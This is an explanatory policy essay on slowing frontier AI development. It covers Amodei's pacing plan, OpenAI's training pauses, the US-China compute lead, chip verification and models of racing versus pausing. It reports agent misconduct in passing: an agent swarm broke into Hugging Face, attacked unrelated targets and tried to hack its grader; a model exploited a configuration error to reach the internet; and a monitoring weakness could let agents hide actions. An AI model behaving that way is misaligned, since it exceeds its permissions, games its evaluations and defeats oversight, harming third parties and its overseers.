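In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei fears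 that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

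His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

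Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law covering the whole plan. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a leading model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. That goes further than OpenAI's June proposal, which would not let the government stop a release.

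The law would also limit recursive self-improvement. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work.

The rule has more effect as progress gets faster. A company that builds a new model every four months would lose the newest model's help for 12 percent of that time under the 14-day rule, and for 75 percent under a 90-day rule. If AI could otherwise build its own successor in a few days, the 14-day rule would allow 26 generations a year and the 90-day rule would allow four.

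In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, the rule will have delayed this by 84 days. He wants companies to stop whether or not their competitors do.

According to Parekh, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This suggests investors didn't expect the plan to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

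### How much time a lead can buy

Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, China would pull ahead, run the same alignment risks and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

This limit sets the total delay. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of that pace, they lose three months of lead each year, and China catches up after two years. By then American AI is six months behind where it would have been. Stopping for six months would produce the same delay.

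According to Parekh, Amodei himself says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. At best, that lead would cover the shorter end of the "year or two" he hopes to gain, and using all of it would leave nothing to bargain with. Any further time would have to come from slowing China too.

Export controls, which Amodei wants to tighten, could provide some of it, and dependence on American models might provide more. *America First*, which calls its own argument speculative, suggests that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere. That would follow if Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation and published methods, because they would have fewer new advances to copy. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this, but a slowdown of several months across the American industry could.

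In the Forethought analysis *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is in compute, where it leads by about nine to one. By his estimate, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could therefore move 71 percent of its research compute to safety and security (1 − 1/3.5) and still match the Chinese lab's pace.

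Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't. At the end of 2025, a national project that pooled all the compute inside China could have used as much as any single American developer, but every other user in China would have had to give up its chips. If America chose pacing, it would need to watch for such a project and might need permission to pool its labs' resources.

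Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of ordinary safety rules at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Some precautions have a larger overhead. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the models it covers. But even if the United States lost a fifth of all its compute to safety, it would still have an eightfold advantage.

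Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everybody else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan requires that a model's owner be able to withdraw it if it is dangerous, but nobody can withdraw a model once the public has downloaded it. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so American companies could still publish weaker models. But Leavy is right that they would struggle to publish their best ones. A democracy that wants the world to use its AI would have to offer cheap access instead.

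### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has already tried pacing on a small scale. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

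A month later, OpenAI had to pause training of its most capable models again, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers this period. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

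The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a specific reason, use the time to fix problems and start again. Eleven days is only about an eighth of the roughly three-month public lead over the best Chinese model. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might lose no time overall, because accidents have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release. That is plausible, though a slower company may still have accidents.

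But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Embedded evaluators would be most useful when a company is deciding whether to resume, provided they could keep it from restarting until they had finished their checks.

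### What pacing needs from government

Each company has a reason to let the others slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who compares the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says survival requires coordination. An agreement could also favor whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

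Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain why AI companies would have trouble slowing development on their own. The companies would have to agree on what to limit, such as a model's abilities or the compute they use for research, and on who would check compliance. An agreement among competitors to hold back might also break antitrust law. The government would need to allow the agreement and then make it binding, because one large developer that refused to join could leave the public at nearly the same risk. In September, President Trump showed no interest in doing this, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

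The government can influence AI companies when it chooses to. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says the administration pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A pacing law would replace that kind of private pressure with published rules that a company could challenge in court.

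Pacing would be failing if evaluators couldn't see the most capable internal models, if a company outside the agreement caught up, or if a year passed without better methods of control. The last would be the easiest to miss, because everyone could keep to the schedule and still learn nothing useful in the extra time.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

An agreement with China could buy more time than the American lead allows, but each government would want proof that the other was complying. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then ran the largest germ-weapons program in history.

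Chips are easier to track than germs. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could register chips at the factory, visit declared sites and compare the chips they find with the records.

They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model, Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their large training runs. Inspectors would collect copies from a random sample of chips and check them against the records by repeating short stretches of training.

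Sampling could work well on declared chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a banned training run. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those 10,000, assuming nobody has tampered with the saved copies.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. If each ran at a full capacity of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of them could finish a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, large enough to fall under California's law, in three weeks. But old chips matter less as the world builds new ones. If the total stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 6 percent of it in three years. So a register that covered only new chips would be useful fairly soon,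 and each year of delay would leave many more chips outside it.

Verifying an agreement still poses several technical problems. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring its answers, so it can resemble ordinary customer use. A chip's owner may be able to alter its built-in software. An inspector who can examine a model's parameters might also steal them, so both countries would have a reason to refuse inspections.

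A limit measured in operations also weakens as methods improve. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same number of operations would produce a model that once needed eight times as many. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and do so faster if AI speeds up the research.

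### The hotline and the talks with China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May and at the White House in September (CSIS, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026). Separate talks on AI were also planned for September, and one consultant expected them to begin with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model. The Center for American Progress didn't expect a treaty but urged both sides to discuss loss of control and begin talking about how to moderate the speed of development.

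The summit's known result is modest. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, the hotline could help Washington explain that the attack was an accident. But it would not show either side how many chips the other had or what the other was training.

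The hotline also depends on somebody answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. The hotline will have proved useful if each government uses it to report an embarrassing incident before journalists find out, and will have failed if calls go unanswered or the two sides only make accusations.

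China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's opposition to American containment, and think the position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return. That will be difficult while Washington is tightening export controls. China might ask for chips in exchange for inspections, and the United States would then have to decide how much of its lead in compute to give up for a reliable agreement.

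### A moratorium out of self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Senator Sanders's bill, by contrast, would make the American ban permanent.

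Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The usual argument against feasibility is that each country would cheat on a halt out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues challenge that argument with the full version of their model of two states.

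As in the simplified version, a safe victory is worth 1, a defeat is worth nothing, C is how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. But in the full model, a state that races alone is more likely to win, though not certain to. If two equal states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

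The model's formulas give a value of C above which each state would rather pause. Here the leader's advantage gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides choose the same policy.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Follower | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

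If two states are evenly matched and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause whether or not they trust each other. If one state has a clear lead, both pause once C is above 3.6. The leader would pause anyway, and the follower then gains too little from racing to justify the risk. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's view that a clear lead makes restraint easier. But if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

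The model is better evidence for a temporary pause than for a lasting ban. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then completely safe. Nobody would win under a lasting ban, so to accept one, the states would have to prefer the world as it is to an even chance of winning. The model also has each state choose only once, although a real government would reconsider as its own research and its rival's progressed.

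Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing a 2023 American executive order on AI safety and the new safety institutes. But President Trump has since revoked that order, and the American and British institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Concern among researchers and the public has not reliably become government policy.

### The power needed to enforce a ban

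Critics also worry about the power a ban would give its enforcers. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American moratorium would help China and "empower bureaucracies." An effective authority would need to know where the chips are, enter private data centers, inspect models and shut down sites. Those powers would also help a government control its citizens' access to AI.

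Inspections under an agreement or a ban might have to expand over time. If better methods keep halving the compute required every eight months, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. A thousand chips could finish that in 12 days. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses as well as a few hundred large sites. Governments might also exempt their own military projects, which would give a few officials sole access to the most capable AI and make a coup easier.

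Supporters of a ban can reply that the race already concentrates power. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their leaders face fewer checks than a nuclear regulator does. Democracies let inspectors into nuclear plants and drug factories without becoming dictatorships. A ban would be less dangerous to democracy if the law limited inspectors' power to large clusters, let companies appeal to courts, applied the same rules to the army and expired unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date would also let voters correct a mistaken ban, but it would make the ban a less reliable promise to China.

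A ban would be failing if inspectors found chips missing from the register, governments kept granting themselves exceptions, or a laboratory's AI showed abilities that its declared compute couldn't explain. By the time such abilities appeared, it might be too late to do much.

### Keeping several options open

A government that doesn't know how dangerous or how close superintelligence is could prepare for several possibilities before committing itself. The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, proposed testing policies against many plausible futures and choosing one that does reasonably well in most of them. Under this approach, the government would also decide which later evidence would make it change course.

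Two more recent RAND publications show why this approach suits AI. In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd identified five national security problems from human-level AI, including decisive new weapons, AI systems that act on their own and general instability. Building faster might help with the weapons but worsen the other two. In 2026, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modeled the race to human-level AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model accounts for the profits a state earns during the race and its beliefs about costs and timing. The best strategy can therefore change as those beliefs change.

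Some measures would help under any of these policies. Better security makes theft harder, and Parrack warns that American labs are not on track to keep out a foreign state. Research on verification would be useful for a treaty, a ban or a domestic speed limit. A tested legal power to stop a training run would help even a country that planned to race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace across labs and countries.

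Keeping options open can easily turn into racing by default. If a government builds data centers quickly but studies verification slowly, after a few years the option to race will be much more developed than the others. The government should therefore publicly set deadlines and triggers, such as a date by which verification must work in a trial or a type of incident that would stop training. The policy would be failing if the triggers kept occurring and the government didn't act.

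### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on a few judgments. The inputs below are invented, not forecasts or estimates from any study.

Let c be the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, and let w be the chance that democracies lead if there is no catastrophe. A democratic lead is worth 1, an authoritarian lead is worth A, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of a policy is:

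(1 − c)(w + (1 − w)A)

Suppose that racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, an 85 percent chance that democracies lead. Pacing lowers those chances to 5 percent and 70 percent. If a democratic lead is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and any other outcome is worth A, then with A at 0.4, racing is worth 0.85 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4), or 0.774, and pacing is worth 0.95 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.4), or 0.779.

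| Assumption | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian lead worth 0.4 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| Authoritarian lead as bad as catastrophe (A = 0) | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Authoritarian lead nearly as good as a democratic one (A = 0.8) | 0.825 | 0.893 |
| A = 0.4, but a democratic winner stays democratic only 70% of the time | 0.643 | 0.659 |

The two policies tie when A is about 0.37. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore choose opposite policies if one thinks an authoritarian lead would be much worse than the other does. With the racing inputs, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point does as much good as raising w by about 1 point if A is 0, 1.8 points if A is 0.4, and 5.7 points if A is 0.8.

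In the last row, a winner that stops being democratic is worth 0.4, the same as an authoritarian lead. A democratic victory is then worth 0.82 on average (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). This lowers both totals, but it lowers racing's more because racing's total depends more on winning.

A also connects this calculation with the moratorium model. When defeat is worth nothing in that model, A equals C/(1 + C), so a person who values an authoritarian lead at 0.4 is in effect setting C at about 0.67. Two equal states with those values would race. A pause between them could hold only if both set A above about 0.61.

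### Evidence that would change the inputs

The estimate of c, the chance of catastrophe, should rise if incidents become more serious or embedded evaluators keep finding hidden problems, and fall if new control methods keep working on much stronger models. With A at 0.4 and the other inputs unchanged, pacing has to bring c down to 5.7 percent or less to beat racing. A 14-day wait is unlikely to cut the risk by almost two-thirds, but a year of successful safety work might.

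The evidence on w is how quickly Chinese labs catch up when American labs slow down. If Parrack is right that the lead in compute protects the United States, pacing may lower w only to 80 percent, and would then need to cut c only to about 12 percent. New evidence of theft, a pooled Chinese project or a collapse of export controls would lower w. Some of these would also lower w under racing, so the choice depends on how much more they lower it under pacing.

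A depends partly on a moral judgment, so evidence alone can't settle it. Repression in Xinjiang is a reason to set A low, at least for people living under the winning government. Signs that an AI lead would be temporary, or that China would leave other countries alone, are reasons to set it higher. If the catastrophe in question is human extinction, setting A at 0 means judging an authoritarian lead to be no better than extinction. That is a very strong claim, since people under a dictatorship can still hope to outlive it.

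The chance that a democratic winner stays democratic depends on whether courts and legislatures keep their power over AI companies and the executive, and it may also depend on the policy chosen. If A is 0, racing is better than pacing whenever both leave the same chance of remaining democratic. But if that chance were 70 percent under racing and more than 76 percent under pacing, pacing would be better even with A at 0. New laws that gave Congress and the courts real control over AI during a slowdown could therefore matter as much as technical progress.

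### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same risk, c, whoever wins, but Amodei expects Chinese developers to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If pacing kept c at 5 percent under an American lead but left it at 15 percent under a Chinese one, the value of pacing would fall from 0.779 to 0.767, slightly below racing. Racing and pacing are so close in the first row of the table that a reasonable change like this reverses their order.

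War could be part of c, but it would need its own estimate, since a longer American lead may make an attack more likely. The formula also leaves out what people lose by waiting for cures or cheaper energy, and it doesn't distinguish a lead of months from a decisive advantage. If no country can turn its lead into power over the others, w matters much less.

The model can't represent a ban unless we add another outcome, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. With A at 0.4, a ban that was certain to hold would be better than both policies if that world were worth more than about 78% as much as a safe democratic lead. A ban that might collapse would be worth less, especially if one country used it to prepare in secret.

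Valuing an agreement also requires an estimate of the chance that China complies. Suppose, again with invented numbers and A at 0.4, that a successful agreement lowers c to 3 percent and leaves w at 70 percent, for a value of 0.795. If China cheats undetected for a long time, the United States returns to racing with only a 50 percent chance of leading, for a value of 0.595. The United States should prefer the agreement to racing only if it is at least 89 percent confident that China will comply. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough to keep w at 75 percent, the required confidence falls to 70 percent. Inspections can therefore make an agreement worthwhile even if China might well cheat.

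The calculation also assumes that a government chooses once, with no chance to learn more about the risk. Suppose racing is equally likely to carry a 5 percent or a 25 percent risk, and a government could find out which before choosing. It would race if the risk were 5 percent, for a value of 0.865, and pace if it were 25 percent, for a value of 0.779. The average is 0.822, which is 0.043 more than it could get by committing to either policy now. Raising the chance of a democratic lead by eight percentage points would add about as much. But the government gains from learning the risk only if it does so while it can still slow down.
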